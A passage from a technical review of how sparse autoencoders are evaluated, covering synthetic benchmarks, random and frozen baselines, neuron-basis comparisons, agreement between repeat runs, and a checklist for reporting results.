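Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also treat each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 is their harmonic mean. Suppose "animal" is present on 1,000 inputs, 300 of which are dogs, and absorption stops the "animal" latent from firing on those 300. If the latent makes no other errors, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.7 and its F1 is 0.82.

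### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features. The features fired independently, with an average of 20 active at a time. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active.

In the first version of the data, every feature fired on 0.625% of inputs. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders (Matryoshka is a nested design described below) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8, whereas TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

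An explained variance of 67% sounds respectable, but on these data a dictionary that has learned nothing comes close to it. The cosine similarity between an activation and a random direction in 100 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Among 3,200 random directions, the 20 that best match a given activation therefore have an average similarity of about 0.28. Scaled by the best factor, their sum explains roughly

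$$\frac{(20 \times 0.28)^2}{(20 \times 0.28)^2 + 20\,(1 - 0.28^2)} \approx 0.63$$

of the activation's squared length. The numerator is the squared length of the part of the sum that points along the activation, and the second term in the denominator comes from the parts that don't. So the three designs that failed were only about 4 percentage points better than random directions would be.

The reason TopK succeeded is less clear. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its hard limit on every input leaves training less room to find alternative codes. But the number of features present varied between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK can follow this variation and TopK can't, so BatchTopK might have been expected to succeed instead. TopK's limit was too low for about 44% of inputs, but that probably did little harm, since a low L0 causes mixing only when features are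 correlated. TopK could therefore still succeed, but this doesn't explain why BatchTopK failed.

TopK's 99.9% also doesn't mean that its latents fire on the right inputs. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, interference from the other features has a standard deviation of nearly half a typical feature's strength. By a rough estimate, even if a linear encoder used all the true directions, only about 7 of the 20 latents it selected would match features present in the input.

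In the second version of the data, firing rates ranged from about 3 inputs in a million to 6.3%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

These percentages count a feature that fires on 3 inputs in a million the same as one that fires on 6% of inputs. If the recovered features are the most frequent ones, the top 8% account for about 55% of all firings, and the top 43% for nearly 99%. Weighted by firings, the three weaker designs look less bad. But explained variance looks worse as a diagnostic, because two dictionaries scored about the same on it even though one had the right direction for nearly every firing and the other for little more than half.

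### A benchmark with correlation and hierarchy

SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 features, of which 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Within a tree, a feature can fire only if its parent does, and siblings never fire together. For example, a tree might have "animal" at the root, with "dog" and "cat" below it. Features are also weakly correlated across trees, and their base firing rates range from 0.05% to 40%.

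The recommended width is 4,096 because a language model probably has more features than any autoencoder has latents. The 4,096 most frequent features account for about 25 of the 34 features active on an average input, which fits the earlier finding that an L0 of about 25 suits most designs.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs on 200 million samples each, with five random seeds per setting. The differences between seeds were tiny.

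| Design | Explained variance, L0 = 25 | MCC, L0 = 25 | F1, L0 = 25 | F1, L0 = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | 0.835 | 0.693 | 0.446 | 0.444 |
| JumpReLU | 0.795 | 0.753 | 0.732 | 0.824 |
| BatchTopK | 0.792 | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.818 |
| Matryoshka | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.879 | 0.860 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.765 | 0.604 | 0.556 | 0.578 |

Matching Pursuit has the highest explained variance in the table, but its latents are the worst detectors. Across the five designs, explained variance has a rank correlation of −0.3 with F1 and zero with MCC. Five designs are too few to estimate a correlation, but they show that the design with the best fit does not always have the best latents.

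Explained variance can also stay almost the same when F1 changes a lot within one design. When L0 fell from 25 to 20, BatchTopK's F1 rose by 9 percentage points, while its explained variance and MCC each fell by less than half a point. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the better result at 20 to absorption, which reduces the number of latents an input needs. At an L0 of 25, some latents therefore fire where they shouldn't. Matryoshka autoencoders did better at 25 than at 20.

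Even the best F1 in the table is well below that of supervised classifiers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression classifier for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using the true firings as labels, and the classifiers' mean F1 was 0.974. So a linear readout can detect these features very accurately, but the autoencoders, which train without labels, didn't learn readouts as good.

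MCC has a lower practical ceiling. According to *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a LessWrong post by one of the benchmark's creators, a decoder with 4,096 directions reached only about 0.87 when trained on the true firings. A dictionary trained to reduce reconstruction error uses its directions partly to compensate for the 12,288 features it has no room for. Matryoshka's 0.793 is therefore about 0.08 below the practical ceiling.

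### Better latents with a worse fit, and the reverse

A Matryoshka autoencoder divides its latents into nested groups, here the first 128, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. Each group has to reconstruct the activation without the later latents, and the loss adds up the errors of all four. This discourages absorption. If the "animal" latent is in the first group and the "dog" latent is in a later one, the first group still has to reconstruct activations for dogs, so leaving "animal" inactive on them increases the loss. At an L0 of 25, the extra reconstruction requirements lowered explained variance by 1.3 percentage points compared with BatchTopK, but F1 was 15 points higher.

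Matching Pursuit has no separate encoder. It finds the decoder direction with the largest projection onto the activation, subtracts that component, and repeats this on the remainder until it has chosen $k$ directions. Its good fit is expected, because each choice can correct for the ones before it, which a single linear map can't do.

To find out why Matching Pursuit's latents were so poor, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the dimension from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. More overlap lowered explained variance for every design except Matching Pursuit, where it raised explained variance but lowered MCC and F1. They conclude that the method uses chance overlaps between directions to fit the activation with latents whose features are absent.

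The LessWrong post reports a similar result for a different encoder, which refines its code over a few steps. With more than three steps, explained variance rose but the latents tracked the true features less well. These results are evidence against comparing encoders by reconstruction at equal L0, because a more powerful encoder can improve the fit without improving the dictionary.

The number of dead latents was no better as a guide. Matching Pursuit never had any, and the L1 autoencoders had no problem with them either, yet these two designs had the worst F1 scores. Matryoshka autoencoders had the most dead latents at low L0, although these still fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive. At an L0 of 15, the dead latents probably did lower the Matryoshka autoencoders' scores, so the count is useful for finding a fault within one design but misleading for comparing designs.

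### Why the two studies rank designs differently

Matryoshka has the best latents on SynthSAEBench but recovered almost nothing in the study by Korznikov and colleagues. TopK clearly did best in that study, but it is not among the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested.

| | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 3,200 in 100 | 16,384 in 768 |
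| Average similarity to the closest other feature | about 0.36 | about 0.15 |
| True L0 | 20, or 20% of $d$ | 34, or 4.4% of $d$ |
| Dependence between features | none | correlation and hierarchy |
| Latents per feature | 1 | 0.25 |
| Main score | recovery of every feature | MCC and F1 |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the data. The Matryoshka loss helps with hierarchy, which the independent features used by Korznikov and colleagues lack. They found that the loss shifted recovery only slightly towards features of middling frequency, losing some of the most frequent ones. Interference between features is also much greater in their data, with a standard deviation of about 0.48 times a typical feature's strength, compared with 0.21 in SynthSAEBench.

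But the data can't fully explain the disagreement, because Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four designs on SynthSAEBench. With $k = 20$, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.644 for TopK, 0.441 for JumpReLU, 0.322 for BatchTopK and 0.309 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka again scored lowest, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it best on the same data.

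The score is part of the reason, since theirs averages over all features instead of only the paired ones. Width probably matters too. TopK reached 0.825 with $k = 100$. If this is an average over all 16,384 features, their dictionaries must have been far wider than the benchmark recommends, because a dictionary of 4,096 latents could not score much above 0.5, even with each latent shared between four features. The training recipe may also have contributed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave Matryoshka its own auxiliary loss, which revives dead latents separately in each group, and found that it improved the results, especially at low L0.

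In these additional runs with $k = 20$, explained variance ranked the four designs in the same order as recovery did, so fit isn't always a bad way to rank designs. It failed when the comparison included designs that trade off fit against latent quality, and it would be hard to know in advance whether a new design does this.

Rankings can also change within one benchmark. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made each feature's strength vary much more between firings, the plain L1 autoencoder had the best MCC of the five designs, though they don't know why. A ranking from synthetic data therefore applies to a particular combination of data, width and score.

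### How far the results carry to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider their data a best case for sparse autoencoders, because the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction. Disappointing results on language models are often attributed to the possibility that the hypothesis may not quite hold there, but that can't explain failures on this data. On this view, a design that can't recover features from such synthetic data is unlikely to recover them from a language model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that, since three of four designs fail even with independent features, more realistic data would only be harder.

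These arguments assume that the synthetic data are easier in every way that matters, which is doubtful. Both studies use feature directions chosen without regard to which features occur together. A trained network can arrange its features to limit interference, as the tiny networks of Elhage and colleagues did, so real features may be easier to separate than random ones. Overlap also depends on the number of dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the overlap in their data is about what a billion random directions would have in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. By the same measure, the overlap in the 100-dimensional data is more than twice as large. The features in those data probably overlap more than a language model's do, although their statistics are simpler.

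The opposite objection is that real features may have a form that these data leave out. If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, there is no single direction for a latent to match, and recovery as defined here doesn't apply. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts may not be linear, and that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so nobody can set the benchmark's parameters to match a real model.

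How closely the synthetic data must resemble a language model depends on the claim. One clear counterexample is enough to show that a correct L0 and a decent explained variance don't guarantee the right features, and these studies provide several. But if the results are used to choose a design for a language model, the synthetic data must resemble the model in whatever makes one design better than another.

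SynthSAEBench provides some evidence that results on synthetic data carry over to language models. It reproduces several patterns already seen on language models, including Matryoshka's good latents and poor fit, and the advantage of classifiers trained on labels. Its creators knew of these patterns beforehand, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

Chanin's audit of SAEBench, the benchmark for autoencoders trained on language models, provides a better test. It included synthetic versions of three SAEBench measures, applied to 35 autoencoders of known quality. One of these, spurious correlation removal, trains a classifier on examples where two concepts always occur together, then switches off the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears. In the synthetic version, better autoencoders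 tended to score worse when many latents were switched off. The same fault appeared on Gemma-2-2B, where scores declined during training when 500 latents were switched off.

Improvements to autoencoders have been harder to transfer. In the LessWrong post, an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran repeated experiments on SynthSAEBench and raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One of its main changes, the encoder with repeated steps, seems to break on language models at the setting that worked best on the benchmark. At gentler settings, any effect was indistinguishable from noise. According to the post, some of the gains may come from overfitting to this one synthetic model. By the post's estimate, testing a single change properly on language models can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing.

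TopK's success is also hard to confirm outside synthetic data. Korznikov and colleagues call this success an artefact of their simplified set-up, because on Gemma-2-2B, TopK autoencoders with partly random weights score nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests. But their main conclusion is that these tests can't show that an autoencoder has found the right features. If so, the tests also can't show that TopK has failed to find them.

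## Comparison with random directions, neurons and repeat runs

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to check latents against, but they can compare a trained dictionary's scores with those of a dictionary that could not have learned any features, such as a set of random directions. A trained dictionary's score of 0.90 on some measure is hardly evidence that training found features if random directions score 0.87, but it is much better evidence if they score 0.45.

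This kind of comparison is called a null test. The comparison dictionary must be unable to learn whatever the score measures. It should also have the same width, L0 and training data as the trained dictionary, because each of these can change the score. If the two dictionaries tie, the score can't be used to distinguish the trained dictionary from one that learned nothing, though the trained dictionary may still be good.

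### Three partly frozen autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines. Each trains like an ordinary sparse autoencoder, with one restriction:

- In the frozen decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder rows keep their random starting values, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

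They trained these baselines and ordinary autoencoders on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 32 latents per dimension and L0 values from 80 to 320. They used four measures:

- Fit is the explained variance.
- For interpretability, a language model describes a latent from the texts on which it fires most strongly. Given only that description, it then judges which of 100 other texts activate the latent. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5.
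- Sparse probing here uses only the single best latent for each label, and guessing again scores 0.5.
- Causal editing copies some latent values from one token to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still complete a sentence about its language with "French". The score is the average of how often the intended change happens and how often everything else stays the same.

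The best baseline came close to the trained autoencoder on every measure: 0.79 against 0.85 for fit, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these figures don't all come from the same baseline, as the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma with an L0 of 160 show:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
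|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained autoencoder in every column, and when the probe can use five latents, the trained autoencoder beats all three by at least 5 points. Across all models and layers at this L0, the trained autoencoder had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing results in 21 and better editing results in 20. Two of the 30 baselines had collapsed and explained essentially no variance. With three seeds per setting, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two autoencoders are equally good.

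The editing scores at the other two sites are of little use for comparing the autoencoders, because hardly any edits succeeded with any of them. An edit that changes nothing still scores about 0.5, because it leaves everything else alone. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.512 and its baselines scored 0.491 to 0.509. On Llama, the trained autoencoder scored 0.533 and its baselines scored 0.482 to 0.519.

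### How random the baselines really are

The previous section's calculation for the 20 best of 3,200 random directions also applies here. On Gemma, the 160 best of 73,728 random directions should explain about 41% of an activation's squared length. On Llama, the 160 best of 131,072 should explain about 30%. With uniformly random directions, the frozen BatchTopK decoder explained 43% of the variance at Gemma's layer 12 and 27% on Llama. These results are close to the calculated values, so the frozen decoder is a proper null for fit. The trained autoencoders explained twice as much variance on Gemma and three times as much on Llama, so explained variance does separate learned directions from random ones.

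The 0.570 in the table is higher because Korznikov and colleagues drew those directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. Such directions tend to point where activations vary most, so they contain some information about the model, though not about its individual features.

The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a rotation of 37°. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction $r$ is almost perpendicular to any given feature direction $w$. The latent can therefore move to

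$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,w$$

which has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the feature. The closest of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.10. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within any latent's permitted range is below $10^{-315}$, so they are right that these latents cannot match arbitrary features closely. But a dictionary whose latents can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the features is able to learn a lot about them.

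They also repeated the experiment with tighter limits. The table adds the largest cosine similarity that a latent could reach with a feature perpendicular to its start, and the frozen decoder with uniformly random directions as the limiting case:

| Minimum similarity to the start | Largest rotation | Reachable similarity to a feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
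| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | about 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that probing and editing are insensitive to how far the directions can move, because both measures barely change between 0.80 and 0.95. For editing, though, the last row suggests that a small rotation accounts for most of the gain over random directions. Removing the final 18° of movement lowers editing by 12 points and explained variance by 26 points.

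Probing accuracy does not fall in the last row, probably because probing never uses the decoder. Probing and interpretability depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder. The frozen encoder is therefore the better null for these two measures. It does clearly worse than the trained autoencoder, with a probing accuracy of 0.638 against 0.721. Only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90.

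Random firing patterns did better than guessing at probing. Korznikov and colleagues explain that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A probing accuracy of 0.72 is therefore much less impressive than it looks next to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the autoencoders themselves.

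The soft-frozen design came from the observation that, in ordinary training, fit can level off long before the decoder directions do. One JumpReLU autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, when most of its decoder directions had barely moved from their random starts. Its explained variance at the end of training was 0.86.

### Autoencoders on random transformers

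The null test can also randomise the language model instead of the autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, as evidence that autoencoders find features even in untrained transformers.

A sparse autoencoder trained on a transformer with random weights can still produce interpretable latents, because the text itself has structure. The transformer gives each token its own embedding, and traces of that embedding remain in later layers. A latent can therefore fire only on "Paris" and get an excellent interpretability score. Such a latent would reflect a real property of the activations, but that property comes from the text and not from anything the model learned.

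Comparing an autoencoder with frozen baselines tests whether training the autoencoder made a difference. An autoencoder could pass this test even if its latents mostly describe the input text. To claim that a latent shows something the language model has learned, a researcher also needs a comparison with random transformers, which tests whether training the language model made a difference.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared public autoencoders for four layers of CLIP, a model that links images and text, with copies that had random weights. They looked at the images that activated rare latents. Some trained latents were clearer than the random ones at layers 3 and 9, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They judged this by eye, so the comparison mainly shows that a few striking examples can be unreliable evidence.

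### A trained dictionary that wins at matched sparsity

Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, uses a sparse autoencoder to predict whether clinical trials will run to completion, and compares its latents with two untrained alternatives. All three use layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where an activation $h$ has 4,096 coordinates:

- the 65,536 latents of a public autoencoder
- 65,536 random directions, $\text{ReLU}(Rh)$ with a random matrix $R$
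- the 4,096 coordinates themselves, $\text{ReLU}(h)$, which Shen calls neurons.

Without any adjustment, the comparison would be meaningless, because the random dictionary would do worse for being dense, whether or not its directions meant anything. A random direction points towards an activation as often as away from it, so about half of the 65,536 random directions are active on any given token. A trial protocol counts as containing a feature if the feature is active on at least one of its tokens. Since the predictor reads up to 512 tokens, nearly every random direction would be present in nearly every protocol.

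To prevent this, Shen keeps only the 24 largest entries per token for the latents and the random directions, and the 2 largest for the neurons. The active fraction is then 0.037% for the latents and the random directions, and 0.049% for the neurons.

| | Latents | Random directions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active per token | 24 | 24 | 2 |
| Mean F1 on 167 expert-labelled attributes | 0.399 | 0.221 | 0.137 |
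| Attributes with F1 above 0.5 | 58 | 19 | 5 |
| Names that pass, strongest passages | 46% | 20% | 25% |
| Names that pass, weak passages included | 25% | 4% | 7% |
| Balanced accuracy, trial completion | 64.8 | 62.9 | 56.9 |

The strongest evidence comes from the expert labels, which mark attributes such as pregnancy or allergy in the entry criteria of 1,000 trials. For each attribute, Shen chose the best single detector from each dictionary on half of the trials and scored it on the other half. The latents and random directions had the same width and L0, so they had equal chances of a lucky match. The latents' mean F1 was 0.18 higher than that of the random directions, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.22.

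The naming test is harder to interpret. One language model named each feature used by the predictor, and a second model, given only the name, had to pick out the ten passages among twenty on which the feature was active. Passing takes about 17 correct answers, which guessing would achieve about once in 800 attempts, so luck doesn't explain why 20% of random directions pass. Random directions do respond to nameable things where they are most active, and an interpretability score based only on the strongest examples will count this in their favor. Only 4% pass when weak activations are included.

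The gap between 46% and 20% probably overstates the autoencoder's advantage. The language model had named 11,082 latents, and those in this test appear to come from a vocabulary of 1,772 that had already passed a similar test. The random directions and neurons were not filtered this way. The comparison on expert labels doesn't have this problem, because it used the whole dictionary.

Matching active fractions is also less fair to the neurons, because it gives them 2 active entries per token against 24 for the latents. Choosing 24 of 65,536 latents can convey about 305 bits, while choosing 2 of 4,096 neurons can convey only 23. Giving the neurons 24 entries would equalise the counts but raise their active fraction to 0.6%. Two dictionaries of different widths can't match on both count and active fraction, so a comparison with neurons should ideally use both settings.

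On the prediction task, the trained dictionary led random directions by 1.8 points, but the interval, from −1.2 to 4.9, includes zero. As in the frozen-baseline experiments, scores on a practical task separated the dictionaries much less than a direct test for particular concepts did. The expert-labelled attributes are also narrower than most sparse-probing labels, so a random direction is less likely to match one by chance.

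Shen also found that one measure fails a null test. The measure was how often a feature fired on passages that a language model wrote from the feature's name. When the passages came from a different feature's name, random directions and neurons still scored 36% to 66%, while latents scored 2% to 4%. The random directions and neurons fired on almost any text, so their scores on passages written from their own names had little to do with those names. Shen therefore relied on a measure that compares a feature's activity on its own passages with its activity on other features' passages.

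At equal width and L0, this trained dictionary has many more latents that detect specific clinical concepts than would be expected by chance, though the results cover only one autoencoder, one layer and one random matrix.

### Neurons as a rival dictionary

The coordinates in that comparison belong to the residual stream, whereas "neurons" usually means the units of the MLP in each transformer layer. Each MLP neuron applies its own nonlinearity, which favors using neurons one at a time in a way that doesn't apply to residual stream coordinates.

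MLP neurons are a strong baseline for sparse autoencoders. They need no additional training, leave no reconstruction error in the MLP's output, and are the same for everyone who studies the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and traces circuits through the neurons directly. In the earlier study of subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M, by contrast, circuits needed far fewer latents than neurons.

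A much stronger claim came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to develop the idea of superposition. In an essay titled *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, quotes its central estimate, from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. (A pole is presumably one sign of a neuron's activation, much like one half of an opposite pair of latents.)

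Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things have one meaning with offshoots. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, they fitted the "pr" pattern too.

He also went back to GPT-2 XL, where in 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons. According to the Hindustan Times, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so any doubt is about what counts as one main meaning. Mowshowitz, who considers the work solid but partly overstated, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures behind the apparent jump are not comparable.

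Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries that explaining part of a neuron's behavior cannot guarantee a complete explanation.

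A null test would help to settle this by measuring how many random directions the same investigators, using the same tools, would judge to have "one main job". The number is probably not zero, since 20% of Shen's random directions had a name that a second model could use. Investigators who keep looking for a unifying idea will also find one more often than those who give up early. A convincing audit would fix each description in advance and test it on new text, including weak activations, for neurons, random directions and latents alike. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is still to come.

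If most MLP neurons do pass such a test, researchers will need a reason to accept the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders trained on MLP activations. The case for autoencoders on the residual stream would change less, because the residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity.

### Whether a second run finds the same latents

If only one dictionary explains the activations sparsely, two training runs that both find it should agree. To compare two runs, researchers pair their latents one to one, much as the MCC pairs latents with true features. They can pair the latents once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions, then check whether the two pairings match.

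The runs need different random starting weights. Two frozen decoders with the same start match perfectly, although neither has learned a direction.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, summarise earlier work on repeat runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different seeds learn substantially different latents. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by the latents are still similar, even across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues then found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur from run to run.

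Dense latents behave similarly. Where the subspace they span is stable, a claim about the subspace can hold even though a claim about any single latent in it would not. Disagreement between runs can also be harmless. If the model has more features than the autoencoder has latents, each run might learn a different subset of those features.

Ghosh and colleagues studied how agreement depends on the amount of training data. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million.

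Most of the usual scores did not reflect this change. Loss recovered was only slightly below the reference at 5 million tokens and very close to it at 25 million. Single-latent probing and interpretability were sometimes better with less data. Two autoencoders can therefore score equally well on a standard benchmark while sharing hardly any latents.

Interpretability scores also depended on which activations the autoencoder was trained on. When Ghosh and colleagues trained on activations that lay far apart instead of a random sample, these scores rose in 79% of matched comparisons, but reconstruction got worse.

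Strict matching has the advantage of a near-zero null level. Among 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so the 29% clearly reflects something learned. Strict matching should also detect the soft-frozen decoder. If two soft-frozen runs from different seeds both move a latent as far as possible towards the same feature, the two latents have a cosine similarity of about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, because their starting directions are almost perpendicular.

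More data will not necessarily bring the agreement to 100%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the total amount of data grows, a run on a fixed fraction of it ends up with the same latents as a run on all of it. But the proof assumes that all the best solutions share the same latents, apart from their order. This assumption fails when L0 is above its true value, because many different dictionaries can then have the same lowest error.

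Agreement between repeat runs does not show that the latents are correct. When L0 is too low, training favors mixtures of features in every run, so the runs may well learn the same mixtures.

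## What a report should contain and what it supports

A bad dictionary can score well on any one of these measurements, but scoring well on all of them is much harder. A copying code has an L0 equal to $d$, random directions fit poorly, and an autoencoder that outputs little more than the mean raises the language model's loss. Readers can check for these failures only if a paper reports these measurements.

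The nine items below synthesize the results in the earlier sections and are not a published standard. They overlap with SAEBench, which also recommends comparing methods at several L0 values.

### Items that need one trained autoencoder

The first six items are cheap. They need only the trained autoencoder and one pass over held-out data.

1. Name the model, the layer, and the data used for training and for evaluation, with the number of tokens and any rescaling. Even the number of silent latents depends on the data. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, use an autoencoder to choose training images for other models. On held-out images from ImageNet, a general photo collection, they class 472 of its 16,384 latents as dead. On a random tenth of a collection of bird photos, about 2,400 images, some 8,400 latents never fire.

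2. Give the width, the model dimension and the method that enforces sparsity, including any extra terms in the loss. An even spread of firing is weaker evidence if the loss rewarded it.

3. Give L0 with its 10th and 90th percentiles, then divide it by the width, by the number of living latents and by $d$. The first ratio can make a copying code look sparse, and the last exposes it.

4. Plot the density histogram, state how many inputs it covers, and count the dead and dense latents. Mendoza-Smith counts a latent as dead if it never fires on 5,000 held-out tokens. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 has a 61% chance of looking dead on that test.

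5. Give the fit on held-out data, with its formula. One of Zhang and colleagues' ReLU autoencoders has a cosine similarity of 0.91 but leaves 60% of the variance unexplained. Chaudhry and colleagues give both an explained variance of 0.505 and a mean squared error of 0.406 for a TopK autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B. The two don't add up to 1, because the error is relative to the activations' full squared length and explained variance is relative to their variance. Their explained variance is also the lenient version, which ignores constant offsets.

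6. Give the clean loss, the loss with the reconstruction in place and the loss under ablation, so that readers can compute the raw excess. KL divergence is a useful addition. A percentage alone can hide a lot. With 293 times fewer learned decoder values, Mendoza-Smith's most compressed autoencoder for Qwen2.5-3B keeps 84% of the loss recovered by an ordinary one. If the ordinary one recovered 95%, the compressed one would recover 80%, and its excess loss would be four times as high.

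### Items that need more training runs

7. Repeat the training at several values of L0, and give the fit, the loss and $c_{\text{dec}}$ at each. This is the main protection against an L0 so low that latents become mixtures.

8. Train with at least two random seeds, preferably three, and report what share of latents recur. Stable scores are no substitute. Over three seeds on Pythia 70M, the explained variance of Chaudhry and colleagues' TopK autoencoders at an L0 of 32 ranged only from 0.759 to 0.760, but this doesn't show whether the runs learned the same latents.

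9. Compare the results with a random baseline of the same width and L0. A frozen baseline needs its own training run, but there are cheaper options for fit. The earlier calculation for random directions needs only L0, $m$ and $d$. In the table, its results are in the last column.

| Autoencoder | L0 | $m$ | $d$ | Explained variance | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* | 32 | 4,096 | 1,280 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
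| Zhang and colleagues, TopK | 32 | 16,384 | 768 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Chaudhry and colleagues, TopK on Pythia 70M | 32 | 4,096 | 512 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Chaudhry and colleagues, TopK on Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 131,072 | 4,096 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Chaudhry and colleagues, adaptive elastic net on Llama 3.1 8B | 34.5 | 131,072 | 4,096 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

All five autoencoders explain more variance than random directions, but the last explains only about twice as much. A stricter comparison reconstructs every input from the same $k$ perpendicular directions, those along which the activations vary most. A researcher can compute these directions without training anything. If this reconstruction fits as well as the autoencoder at the same L0, the autoencoder's good fit is not evidence of sparse features.

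The last three items take far more compute for some autoencoders than for others. The text-to-speech autoencoder has about 10.5 million weights and trains on a single GPU. Most of the compute goes into extracting the activations, which further runs can reuse, so a sweep with several seeds would be practical. The autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B have about 1.1 billion weights, and Chaudhry and colleagues consider exhaustive tuning at that size prohibitive. They give ranges over three seeds for Pythia 70M but not for Llama.

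### What four papers report

The table compares four papers from 2026. When a paper covers several settings, the ratios are for its main one, except for Chaudhry and colleagues, whose ratios are for an L0 of 32 on each model.

| | Text-to-speech study | Mendoza-Smith | Zhang and colleagues | Chaudhry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | IndexTTS2, layer 16 | Pythia 70M, layer 3, and three other models | DINOv3-B (images), layer 11 | Pythia 70M, layer 3; Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 |
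| L0 / $m$ | 0.78% | 1.6% | 0.20% | 0.78%; 0.024% |
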